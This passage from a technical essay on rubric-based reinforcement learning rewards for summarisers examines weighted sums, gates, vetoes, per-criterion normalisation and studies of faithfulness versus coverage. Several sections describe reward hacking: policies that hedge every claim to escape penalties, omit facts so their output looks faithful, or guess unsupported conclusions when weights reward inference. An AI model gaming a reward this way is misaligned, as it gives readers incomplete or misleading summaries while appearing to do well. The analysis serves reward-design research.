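- Unsupported inference: the summary draws a conclusion that goes beyond the text.
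- Causal fabrication: it claims that one event caused another when the text only mentions both.
- Detail fabrication: it invents a specific detail, such as the name of a bank that the text leaves unnamed.
- Omission of qualifiers: it turns a tentative statement into a definite one, such as "may acquire" into "will acquire".
- Over-generalisation: it turns a statement about, say, retail clients in one region into a statement about everyone.

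To test for these faults, the researchers had a model write financial texts designed to provoke them. The texts for unsupported inference give raw figures without interpretation, to see whether a summariser will add that the figures suggest a strong performance. All ten types of fault count as hallucinations, and a summary fails if either of two separate judgements identifies one. This definition is strict, but a reward based on the types could treat a modest inference differently from an invented bank. The types also distinguish drawing a conclusion from overstating one. For example, "Johnny is probably their son" and "Johnny is their son" rest on the same evidence, but only the first expresses doubt.

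Pawar and colleagues also sampled ten summaries of each text. For 99% of the texts with a hallucination, all ten summaries had nearly the same overall meaning. Their similarity measure compares whole summaries, so it could miss a difference in one detail. Still, if every summary in a GRPO group contains the same unsupported conclusion, training on that group does nothing to discourage it.

### Rubrics that pay for conclusions

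Some rubrics give credit for inference. One example is *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and compile long reports, which is a different task from summarising a single source. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The criteria have weights from −5 for a severe fault to +5 for an essential merit. Two of the six categories sound like criteria for inference.

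The "Synthesis of Information" category measures whether the report connects information from several sources or parts of the question, "rather than merely listing facts". For a prompt about studies of renewable energy, this means identifying overall trends. "Implicit Requirements" covers points that a well-informed person would expect even though the prompt doesn't mention them. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should also include side effects or costs.

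Only the synthesis criterion is really about inference. The other requires the writer to infer what the reader needs, but the writer may meet that need by looking up an additional fact. If a designer copied this second criterion unchanged into a summary rubric, it could reward a summary for listing side effects that the source never mentions, which a strict faithfulness judge would penalise.

These two categories accounted for 45% to 50% of the criteria that the tested systems failed. That share partly reflects how many implicit criteria the benchmark contains, so it doesn't measure how much worse systems are at inference than at everything else. But failure rates for explicit facts and for communication were below 20%, which suggests that systems have room to improve if training rewards synthesis.

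The synthesis wording doesn't require the conclusion to follow from the evidence. Sharma and colleagues leave that to other criteria, which check citations and subtract points for factual errors. In a summary rubric, it would be safer to put the condition in the criterion itself: "The summary states a useful conclusion that the source supports but does not spell out." A short example after the criterion may also help. They found that such examples improved agreement between judges and people by about three percentage points, whereas having a language model expand the criteria reduced it by 15 to 20.

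### What the weights teach

Suppose a rubric weights faithfulness at 0.6, inference at 0.2 and coverage at 0.2. A summary with ten supported claims and no inferences gets full marks for faithfulness and coverage, so it scores 0.8. If the policy then replaces a minor claim with an inference that the source doesn't support, without reducing coverage, faithfulness drops from 1 to 0.9 and the score falls by 0.06. But if the judge gives full credit for inference, that adds 0.20, and the summary scores 0.94.

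| Summary | Weighted sum | Reward if every claim must be supported |
|---|---|---|
| No inference | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unsupported inference, credited | 0.94 | 0 |
| Unsupported inference, not credited | 0.74 | 0 |
| Supported inference, credited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the weighted sum, the policy learns to guess. Faithfulness has three times the weight of inference, but that weight is spread over ten claims, while a single sentence can earn all the credit for inference. In a summary with fifty claims, one unsupported inference would reduce the weighted faithfulness score by only 0.012.

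An accurate judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If the judge gives credit only for inferences that the source supports, a supported inference gains 0.20 and an unsupported one loses 0.06. Guessing then raises the average reward as long as more than 23% of the guesses are supported. A policy trained on this reward could write three unsupported conclusions for every supported one and still score higher than if it had drawn none.

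If the reward instead falls to zero whenever any claim lacks support, the same guess loses the whole reward. Under a definition as strict as the one in *AgenticSum*, every inference has this effect, and the policy learns to make none. A looser definition allows safe inferences. In this example, an inference raises the expected reward if its chance of passing is above 80%, because the policy is risking 0.8 for a possible 1.0. But the judge's mistakes also lower that chance. When George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts, they agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. A judge that errs in this direction would teach the policy to avoid even good inferences if they look unusual.

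George and Stuhlmüller's formula is a less strict version of the same rule. They multiply the probabilities that each claim is correct and use the product to detect summaries with hallucinations. If a designer used this product as a reward, an inference with a 50% chance of being correct would halve the reward, however likely the other claims were to be correct.

Vachhani and colleagues warn that penalising valid inferences during training could produce notes that are technically faithful but clinically incomplete. They base this prediction on the incentive the penalty would create, and did not train a model to test it.

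### How to reward only the good inferences

One remedy is to take inferences out of the faithfulness score and grade them separately, adding $a$ to the reward for each one that the source supports and subtracting $b$ for each one that it doesn't. If $p$ is the chance that an inference passes, drawing it pays when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, the policy gains only from conclusions with more than an 80% chance of passing. The designer can set a higher threshold for diagnoses than for family relationships, which an ordinary faithfulness score doesn't allow. But the judge must first sort claims into statements, inferences and inventions, and the annotators' disagreements suggest that this will be unreliable for borderline cases. The judge might also credit a conclusion that the summary never draws. Crediting unstated content made up 17.9% of the judge errors that Mahmoud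 and colleagues analysed.

Another remedy is to require the policy to mark its inferences, as in "Johnny is probably their son", so that the reader knows which claims to check. The judge then needs instructions on how to score marked inferences. In one of George and Stuhlmüller's examples, a summary reports that immigration reduced waiting times for outpatients, "suggesting that" policies affecting population could influence waiting times and costs. GPT-4 judged that this might be a reasonable inference but still failed it. The wording also leaves unclear whether the study or the summariser drew the conclusion, so the marking should make that clear.

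Marking inferences with hedges can also lead to reward hacking, because if a hedge protects any claim from a penalty, the policy can hedge everything. "Greg may have to stay late" misreports the dialogue, because Greg says he has to. "Perhaps Greg's boss has threatened to fire him" is still an invention. The judge would have to check that the hedge matches the strength of the evidence, which is harder than checking for a hedge.

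A designer could also require the policy to list, outside the summary itself, the passages that support each inference. The policy could cite "honey" and the kindergarten days for the claim about Johnny, but it would have no passage to cite for the threat from Greg's boss. The list gives the judge less text to search and should catch many inventions. It is less effective against faulty reasoning, because a policy can quote a real passage and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The immigration example starts from a real finding and goes too far only in the next step.

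Some good inferences also depend on knowledge that isn't in the source. In Vachhani and colleagues' example, the note plans a treatment without penicillin. The conversation mentions the patient's allergy, but the judge has to know that the standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A rule that accepts only quotations from the source would reject this inference, even though the inference protects the patient.

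The simplest remedy is to give credit only for entailed conclusions. Judges can check these fairly well: Ravichander and colleagues' verifier agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 facts from news summaries, even though it used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated. The policy could still point out that nobody has agreed to pick up Johnny, but it would have to leave out that he is their son. Losing such inferences seems minor in a news summary, but in a clinical note the rule would exclude the ulcer diagnosis, which is one of the main things the next doctor would look for.

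These remedies work better together than alone. A rubric can treat entailed conclusions as ordinary supported claims, with no bonus for drawing them. It can give likely conclusions a small bonus if the policy marks them as inferences and identifies its evidence, and a larger penalty if the evidence is too weak. The rules can also differ between parts of a document. In a clinical note, a marked inference belongs in the diagnosis section, but the plan should contain only what the doctor decided.

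## What do weights and priority orderings do to the reward?

Weights determine how much the policy can lose on one criterion, in exchange for a gain on another, and still earn a higher reward. One credited inference can therefore offset an unsupported claim. Other rules for combining grades, such as gates, limit or prevent these trade-offs.

Suppose a policy writes three summaries of one article, and a judge gives them these invented grades:

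| Summary | Coverage | Faithfulness | Inference | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Summary A contains three of the article's ten key facts and makes no mistakes. Summary C contains all ten and draws useful conclusions, but it is wordy, and the article doesn't support 40% of its claims. Summary B falls between them on every criterion.

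### Weights as exchange rates

Each of these sets of weights, listed in the same order as the grades, has a different winner:

| Weights | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage first (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.84 | C |
| Equal (0.25 each) | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.70 | B |
| Faithfulness first (0.15, 0.6, 0.05, 0.2) | 0.845 | 0.83 | 0.60 | A |

The policy can give up some faithfulness for each unit of coverage it gains without losing reward. The limit is the coverage weight divided by the faithfulness weight, which is 2.5 for the coverage-first weights and 0.25 for the faithfulness-first weights.

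In the earlier bridge example, one more key fact added 0.1 to coverage, and one false claim took 0.125 from faithfulness. With the coverage-first weights, adding one key fact and two false claims leaves the policy's reward unchanged. With the faithfulness-first weights, the policy needs five more key facts to offset a single false claim.

The same arithmetic explains why B wins over a wide range of weights. Moving from A to B raises coverage by 0.4 and lowers faithfulness by 0.1, while moving from B to C raises coverage by another 0.3 and lowers faithfulness by 0.3. When only these two criteria count, A is best only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of coverage, and C is best only if coverage has the larger weight. The faithfulness-first weights have a ratio of exactly four, so A and B tie on these two criteria, and A's lead of 0.015 comes from its conciseness.

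The group advantages for the first and last sets of weights are:

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage first | −1.34 | +0.27 | +1.07 |
| Faithfulness first | +0.77 | +0.64 | −1.41 |

With the coverage-first weights, training reinforces C four times as strongly as B. With the faithfulness-first weights, it reinforces A and B almost equally, and its main effect is to make summaries like C rarer. Once the policy has stopped writing summaries like C, however, a group with equal numbers of A and B has advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards even when the spread is tiny. The policy then learns to give up more than half of its coverage for a reward only 0.015 higher.

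### Stated and effective weight

Substituting the weighted sum into the formula for the advantage, with weights that add up to 1, gives

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k} w_k\,(g_{ik} - \bar{g}_k)$$

where $\bar{g}_k$ is the group's average grade on criterion $k$. This is why a criterion has no effect when all the summaries get the same grade on it. If A, B and C all had 0.9 for faithfulness, the bracket would be zero, and a weight of 0.6 would do nothing. The rewards would be 0.785, 0.83 and 0.78, and B would win on the other criteria.

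The other criteria would also have about five times as much effect on the advantages as before, because their differences would stay the same while $\sigma$ would fall from 0.112 to 0.022. If the summaries in a group differ on only one criterion, its weight cancels out, so a weight of 0.05 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.95.

When the grades do differ, a criterion's pull depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its grades. Calculating this product for each criterion and dividing by the total gives an effective weight. For the three summaries and the faithfulness-first weights, the results are:

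| Criterion | Spread (standard deviation) | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.29 | 15% | 18% |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 60% | 44% |
| Inference | 0.41 | 5% | 9% |
| Conciseness | 0.34 | 20% | 29% |

Faithfulness loses more than a quarter of its stated weight because the summaries differ less on it than on any other criterion. *Two is better than one* (2026), a study of training with two rewards that included tests on school mathematics, likewise finds that adding the rewards before normalising them weakens the less variable one by exactly the ratio of their standard deviations. *Decomposer* (2026), on converting symbolic music into computer programs, also warns that a highly variable reward can dominate despite the intended weights.

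For summaries, this probably reduces the influence of faithfulness more often than it increases it. If a policy already writes mostly accurate summaries, their faithfulness scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while their coverage scores still have one of 0.2. Even with three times the weight, faithfulness would then have less than a third of coverage's influence. Rare errors would lower the policy's reward only slightly, although they may be the errors that matter most to readers.

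Equal weights can produce uneven results, as an experiment on real summaries shows. In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, a study from the car maker Li Auto, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on news articles and US bills, giving every part of the reward the same weight. An automatic scorer called UniEval graded the summaries on qualities including "consistency", or faithfulness.

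| Texts | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Fluency before | Fluency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| News articles | 0.820 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.922 |

The model became more fluent and slightly less faithful on the bills, but much more faithful and slightly less fluent on the news articles. Both times, the largest gain was on the criterion with the lowest score before training, which had the most room to improve. UniEval supplied both the reward and the final scores, so people might have judged the changes differently. A designer who saw only the news results could easily have concluded that equal weights protect faithfulness.

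*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that conflicting criteria can cancel in the sum and bring its standard deviation close to zero, and that dividing by such a small number turns noise into large advantages. This happens to a lesser degree with the three summaries. Coverage and inference rise from A to C while faithfulness and conciseness fall, so at equal weights the rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.066, although each criterion's is at least 0.17. If the judge mistakenly gave C a 0.4 for conciseness instead of a 0.2, C would overtake B. Such a reversal is quite possible, because judges make more mistakes on conciseness than on coverage.

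### Normalising each criterion separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, change the order of the calculation. They normalise each criterion within the group before applying the weights:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{g_{ik} - \bar{g}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the grades on criterion $k$. A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding criteria doesn't make the advantages larger. With equal weights, the method changes what happens to C:

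| Method, at equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −1.40 | +0.89 | +0.51 |
| Separate normalisation, before rescaling | −0.14 | +0.23 | −0.09 |

The two methods use different scales, so only the signs and the order are comparable. Ordinary GRPO reinforces C, a summary in which four in ten claims are unsupported. Separate normalisation uses the same grades and weights but suppresses C, because faithfulness has its full weight of one quarter.

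Separate normalisation can also distinguish summaries with the same total. If the rubric had only coverage and faithfulness, equally weighted, B and C would both earn 0.8, and ordinary GRPO would treat them identically. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that ordinary GRPO treats any outputs with equal weighted sums this way, and shows that separate normalisation generally gives them different advantages. In this example, B would be above the average and C below it.

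Equal totals can still produce equal advantages, however, as in an example from Liu and colleagues. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so each totals 1. The researchers expect their method to give these outputs non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the normalised scores cancel, so all three advantages are zero.

The method also gives small differences in grades as much influence as large ones. Faithfulness grades of 0.98, 0.99 and 1 have the same normalised values as grades of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the small differences are only the judge's errors, those errors get the full weight of faithfulness. The formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero when all the grades are equal, but it does little to reduce the influence of small errors. A criterion whose grades are all equal still has no effect, as under ordinary GRPO.

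The effect of a weight also depends on how hard the criterion is to meet, whichever formula the designer uses. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they cut the weight of length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers to competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Their explanation is that the length limit is much easier to meet than correctness, so the model meets it first almost regardless of the weights. The same could happen with summaries, since cutting a sentence is easier than finding a missing key fact.

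Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, tried to avoid choosing weights. They trained a news summariser on one reward for including important words and another for sentences that follow from a human-written summary, using the two in alternate batches instead of adding them. Alternating still weights the rewards implicitly. The balance depends on how many batches use each reward and on how much each reward varies, because their method makes larger updates when the difference in reward is larger.

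### Strict rankings and gates

With a weighted sum, enough coverage can compensate for almost any loss of faithfulness. A designer who doesn't want this has to use another rule. The table applies five such rules to A, B and C. Under the gates, a summary that passes gets the average of its other three grades, and one that fails gets zero.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking by faithfulness | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A |
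| Gate at 0.8 faithfulness | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0 | B |
| Gate that requires every claim to be supported | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Faithfulness times the average of the other grades | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.44 | B |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.75 | B |

A strict ranking compares summaries on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Ties are rare when the grades are fine-grained. B has one unsupported claim in ten, so its faithfulness is 0.9. A summary with one unsupported claim in eleven has a faithfulness of 0.909 and ranks above B, even if it omits nearly every key fact. Most ties will be between summaries with no unsupported claims. Coverage could therefore still decide many comparisons if the policy rarely makes such claims, but otherwise it has almost no influence.

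GRPO needs a number, and a designer can turn the ranking into one by giving faithfulness a very large weight. If $\delta$ is the smallest possible difference between two faithfulness grades, and the weights add up to 1, the ranking is certain to hold only if

$$w_{\text{faithfulness}} > \frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

For a pass-or-fail grade, $\delta$ is 1 and any weight above 0.5 is enough. For grades in steps of 0.1, the weight must exceed 0.91. For steps of 0.01, it must exceed 0.99, which leaves less than 0.01 for all the other criteria combined. This is why the faithfulness-first weights are not a strict ranking, even though faithfulness has more weight than everything else combined.

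Coarser grades restore some of the lower-ranked criteria's influence. If every summary with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 counts as equally faithful, A and B tie on faithfulness, and B wins on coverage. A designer can also set priorities within a single criterion, for example by giving credit for optional key facts only when the summary contains all the required ones.

A gate works in a similar way but needs only one threshold. With a gate at 0.8, C gets zero reward, and B scores higher than A because it does better on the remaining criteria. The advantages are +0.24 for A, +1.09 for B and −1.33 for C. Faithfulness above the threshold adds nothing to the reward, so a summary with ten claims can contain two unsupported ones without a penalty. If adding claims raises coverage, the reward favors adding them even when those two are unsupported. At the threshold, one claim decides whether the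 summary earns any reward, so one mistake by the judge can reduce the reward to zero.

Requiring every claim to be supported removes the allowance, but it also removes most of the information in the grades. B and C both get a reward of zero and the same advantage, −0.71, although C has four times the rate of unsupported claims. Without A, every reward in the group would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

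This could happen often with long summaries. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported. A summary with thirty claims then passes about 4% of the time, and 71% of groups of eight contain no summary that passes. With ten claims, a summary passes 35% of the time, so the gate also favours summaries with fewer claims.

Some gates withhold only one part of the reward. Liu and colleagues use these to set priorities, so that the policy earns the easier reward only if the more important one reaches a threshold. In their mathematics experiment, an answer earned credit for its length only if it was correct, which largely prevented an early fall in correct answers. For summaries, a designer could give credit for conciseness only when coverage is at least 0.5. At equal weights, A's reward would fall from 0.575 to 0.325, while B and C would keep theirs. The policy could no longer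 earn credit for conciseness by leaving out most of the article.

### Vetoes

A veto cancels credit when the judge finds a particular fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Another model writes a rubric of about seven items for each question. "Essential", "important" and "optional" items have weights from 1 to 5, and an answer earns the weighted share of the items it satisfies. Half of the main reward comes from this share and half from the final answer. The rubric can also list "pitfalls", which are likely mistakes or hallucinations. If the judge confirms that an answer contains one, it loses both halves of the main reward.

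Pitfalls have weights of −1 or −2, but the choice between them seems to make no difference, since any confirmed pitfall cancels all of this credit. The veto doesn't apply if the judge's call fails or its output is unreadable, but an answer still loses all of this credit if the judge confirms a pitfall by mistake. That risk is greater because the judge never sees the image and relies on the wording of the item, so a badly worded pitfall could veto correct answers.

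The rubrics also give higher priorities more items. Under the guidelines for writing them, faithfulness to the image should come far ahead of reasoning, and reasoning ahead of following instructions. In the finished rubrics, 59% of the items concern faithfulness to the image, 29% reasoning and 12% following instructions. The researchers don't test the veto separately, so we can't tell from their results whether it helps.

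In a summary rubric, a veto would depend on the kind of error rather than the number of errors. For the bridge article, "claims that the bridge has collapsed" would be a sensible pitfall to list. A summary with that one error would receive zero reward, while one with the wrong repair price would lose only a little. This matches the harm better than counting errors does. But the rubric's writer has to foresee the error, because an unlisted claim of collapse would lower the reward no more than the wrong price does. A gate on overall faithfulness instead covers every claim but treats all errors as equally serious.

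### Rules that favour balance

A softer rule multiplies the reward by a penalty factor instead of cutting it to zero. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), which compares methods from engineering optimisation, describes this for solutions that break a constraint. A factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weighted sum according to how serious the violation is. The table's fourth rule uses faithfulness as the factor. C's reward drops from 0.73 to 0.44 but stays above zero, so the policy can learn from a group in which every summary has errors. Squaring the factor lowers C's reward to 0.26.

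The harmonic mean of coverage and faithfulness is

$$H = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{faithfulness}}{\text{coverage} + \text{faithfulness}}$$

One low grade keeps the result low, as in Li and colleagues' topic reward. The formula also gives B and C different results, even though their ordinary averages are the same.

In a weighted sum, the exchange rate is the same for every summary. In the harmonic mean, it depends on the current grades. For small changes, the amount of faithfulness that the policy can give up for a unit of coverage is

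$$\left(\frac{\text{faithfulness}}{\text{coverage}}\right)^2$$

This is about 11 for A, 1.7 for B and 0.36 for C. The rule therefore encourages the policy to add facts to a summary like A and remove false claims from one like C, without anyone changing the weights during training. In their work on news and bills, Song and colleagues multiply the grades for a similar reason, since a balanced summary has a larger product than an uneven one with the same sum.

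The harmonic mean is less suitable for criteria that a good summary doesn't have to meet. If the formula included all four grades, A would score zero just because it draws no inference. On articles that don't call for an inference, the policy would have to invent one to earn any reward. Designers could avoid this by applying the harmonic mean only to coverage and faithfulness and adding a small bonus for good inferences.

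### Outcomes that no weights can reach

Adjusting the weights can make any of A, B and C the winner, but some good summaries can't win under any weights. Suppose that the policy can't write B, and that the best balanced summary it can write is D, with grades of 0.6, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.55. The averages of A's and C's grades are 0.65, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, slightly higher than D's on every criterion. Whatever the weights, D's reward is therefore lower than the average of A's and C's rewards, so at least one of A and C gets a higher reward than D.

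D can still be the best choice. A is worse on coverage and C is worse on faithfulness, so neither beats D on everything. D's lowest grade is 0.45, compared with 0 for A and 0.2 for C. A gate at 0.7 faithfulness would also select D from the three.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical explanation of this limit, which they describe as already well known. Each possible summary is a point on a graph, with coverage on the horizontal axis and faithfulness on the vertical one. Points with the same reward lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best summary is the first point this line touches as it slides inwards from the top right. If the outermost points form an outward curve, each of them can be reached with some slope. If the curve has a dent, the line always touches a point on one side of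 the dent first, so no set of weights selects the summaries inside it.

*ParetoChat* (2026) calls such outcomes "unsupported", an optimisation term unrelated to whether a source supports a claim. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that weighted sums are risky when the shape of the curve is not known in advance, because they tend to select extreme solutions.

For a summariser, the shape of the trade-off curve probably depends on where the errors come from. If the first key facts are easy to state correctly and the last few are obscure, each gain in coverage lowers faithfulness more than the one before. The curve then bends outwards, and weights can reach any point on it. A dent could appear if the policy is perfectly accurate when it copies sentences but makes many errors once it starts combining them. A little combining would then reduce faithfulness a lot, and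 further combining would reduce it only slightly more. Experiments would have to show which case is more common. One sign of a dent would be that balanced weights keep producing extreme summaries.

A policy can also reach a balanced average without writing any balanced summaries. If it writes A half the time and C half the time, its average grades are better than D's on every criterion, so mixing fills the dent in the averages. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this kind of policy a mixture policy, which chooses among several fixed policies with set probabilities. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), policies that are best under some set of weights are enough to build the other trade-offs once such random choices are allowed.

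It doesn't help anyone who reads only one summary. Half the readers get three key facts out of ten, and the other half get a text in which four claims in ten lack support. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) distinguishes between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of the individual outcomes. Taking the lowest grade as the score makes the difference clear:

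| Policy | Lowest of the average grades | Average of each summary's lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes D | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Writes A or C with equal probability | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The mixture looks slightly better in the first column but much worse in the second, which is closer to what readers experience. GRPO computes a reward for each summary, so a gate or a harmonic mean penalises an unbalanced summary even when the policy's averages are good. But researchers often track training by the average grade on each criterion, and those averages would look better for the mixture than for a policy that always writes D. They would have to look at the grades of individual summaries to detect the problem.

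## What happens when faithfulness comes first?

If a reward penalises unsupported claims but not missing facts, the policy can raise it by saying less. Suppose an article has five key facts, and the policy has a 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% chance of stating each one correctly. It can write a summary with only the safest fact, with the safest two, and so on:

| Facts stated | Expected share of claims that are correct | Chance that every claim is correct | Average of that chance and expected coverage |
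|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The summary with one fact scores best on both measures of faithfulness. When coverage makes up half of the reward, the best summary has three facts and leaves out the two that the policy is most likely to get wrong.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of long answers to factual questions, describes the same shortcut. An answer with one fact and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision if every fact is correct, but the first is far easier to write.

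Training doesn't have to end there, because the policy usually starts as a model that writes reasonably full texts, and the penalty for drifting from that model keeps it close. We would need experiments to find out how much the policy leaves out in practice.

### Summarisers trained on faithfulness alone

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained news summarisers with a reward that ignored coverage. Their articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC stories in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. A classifier estimated whether each article entailed its summary. The reward was

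$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{article entails summary}) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(\text{summary})}{\pi(\text{summary})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the summary and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it stronger.

The researchers compared two settings of $\alpha$ for a model with 11 billion parameters. They also changed how varied the sampled summaries were, so $\alpha$ isn't the only difference. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary by answering yes-or-no questions.

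| | Before training | $\alpha$ = 0.2 | $\alpha$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepts | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| Ratings: fully supported | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Ratings: captures the main idea | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Ratings: concise | 35% | 45% | 61% |

Summaries became 18% shorter with the weaker anchor, but people also found them more faithful, more concise and better at conveying the main idea. The policy used more of the article's own words without copying long passages. Putting faithfulness first had no obvious drawback in these results.

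Part of the explanation is that the original model's summaries contained many invented details that could be cut. The opening sentence of a news story often gives names and figures that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. Raters found only 24% of the reference summaries fully supported, so a model trained to imitate them had learned to invent such details. Cutting an invented detail makes a summary both more faithful and more concise. When the researchers repeated the training on Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94% of summaries, the average length fell by only about one word.

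The ratings also couldn't reflect most omissions, because raters judged whether the summary captured the main idea, not how many key facts it contained. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary changed during training and the classifier's verdict changed too, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The later version kept the arrests but left out the suspected offence. A rater could fairly say that it still captured the main idea, but checking it against a list of key facts would probably reveal the omission.

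The smallest of three models, with 220 million parameters, took the shortcut much further. Its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, while those of the two larger models changed only slightly under the same settings. The researchers suggest that a larger original model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty for drifting from it more effective.

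The classifier accepted 95% of the final summaries, but people found only 57% fully supported. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that the article didn't mention. The classifier accepted most summaries with these errors, so training did little to remove them, even as the policy learned to omit details that were in the article.

### One training set, five rewards

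Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared faithfulness and coverage directly in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to write long answers. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and the other half were open questions. For each model, they changed only the reward.

Their faithfulness grade, $G$, is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. For coverage, two language models each listed the points that a good answer to a prompt should contain, marking each as required or optional. A third model merged the two lists. If an answer covers $r$ of $r_t$ required points and $o$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

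$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r}{r_t} & \text{if any required point is missing} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o}{o_t} & \text{if all required points are present} \end{cases}$$

Optional points count only when an answer includes every required point. If a list has eight required and two optional points, an answer with seven required points and both optional ones scores 0.7. Adding the last required point raises the score to 1. If a list has no optional points, a complete answer scores 0.8.

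The five rewards were:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | $G$ |
| Faithfulness, detail and preference | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1P$ |
| Equal mix | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Mix with preference | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

Here $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The results are averages over four benchmarks and two judges. Faithfulness is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and each claim is a factual sentence.

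| Reward | Qwen: faithfulness | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: faithfulness | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Faithfulness, detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Equal mix | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Mix with preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
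| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Training for faithfulness alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers, but the answers became shorter and covered less. Training for coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims, but fewer than one in ten answers were free of unsupported sentences. DeepSeek showed the same pattern but lost more coverage.

The two models differed under the equal mix. Qwen kept less than a quarter of the gain in faithfulness, while DeepSeek kept almost all of it and its coverage rose well above the untrained model's. Both models had the same formula and weights, so the size of the trade-off depends on the model as well as the reward.

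Rewarding detail and general preference didn't restore DeepSeek's coverage, and the formula may explain why. Going from 8 supported sentences to 20 adds only about 0.08 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence subtracts a full point. The detail term also rewards any supported sentence, whether or not it addresses a point on the list.

In early attempts to train DeepSeek on faithfulness alone, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The researchers then gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge properly. The results in the table come from runs with this penalty, which blocked the most extreme version of the shortcut.

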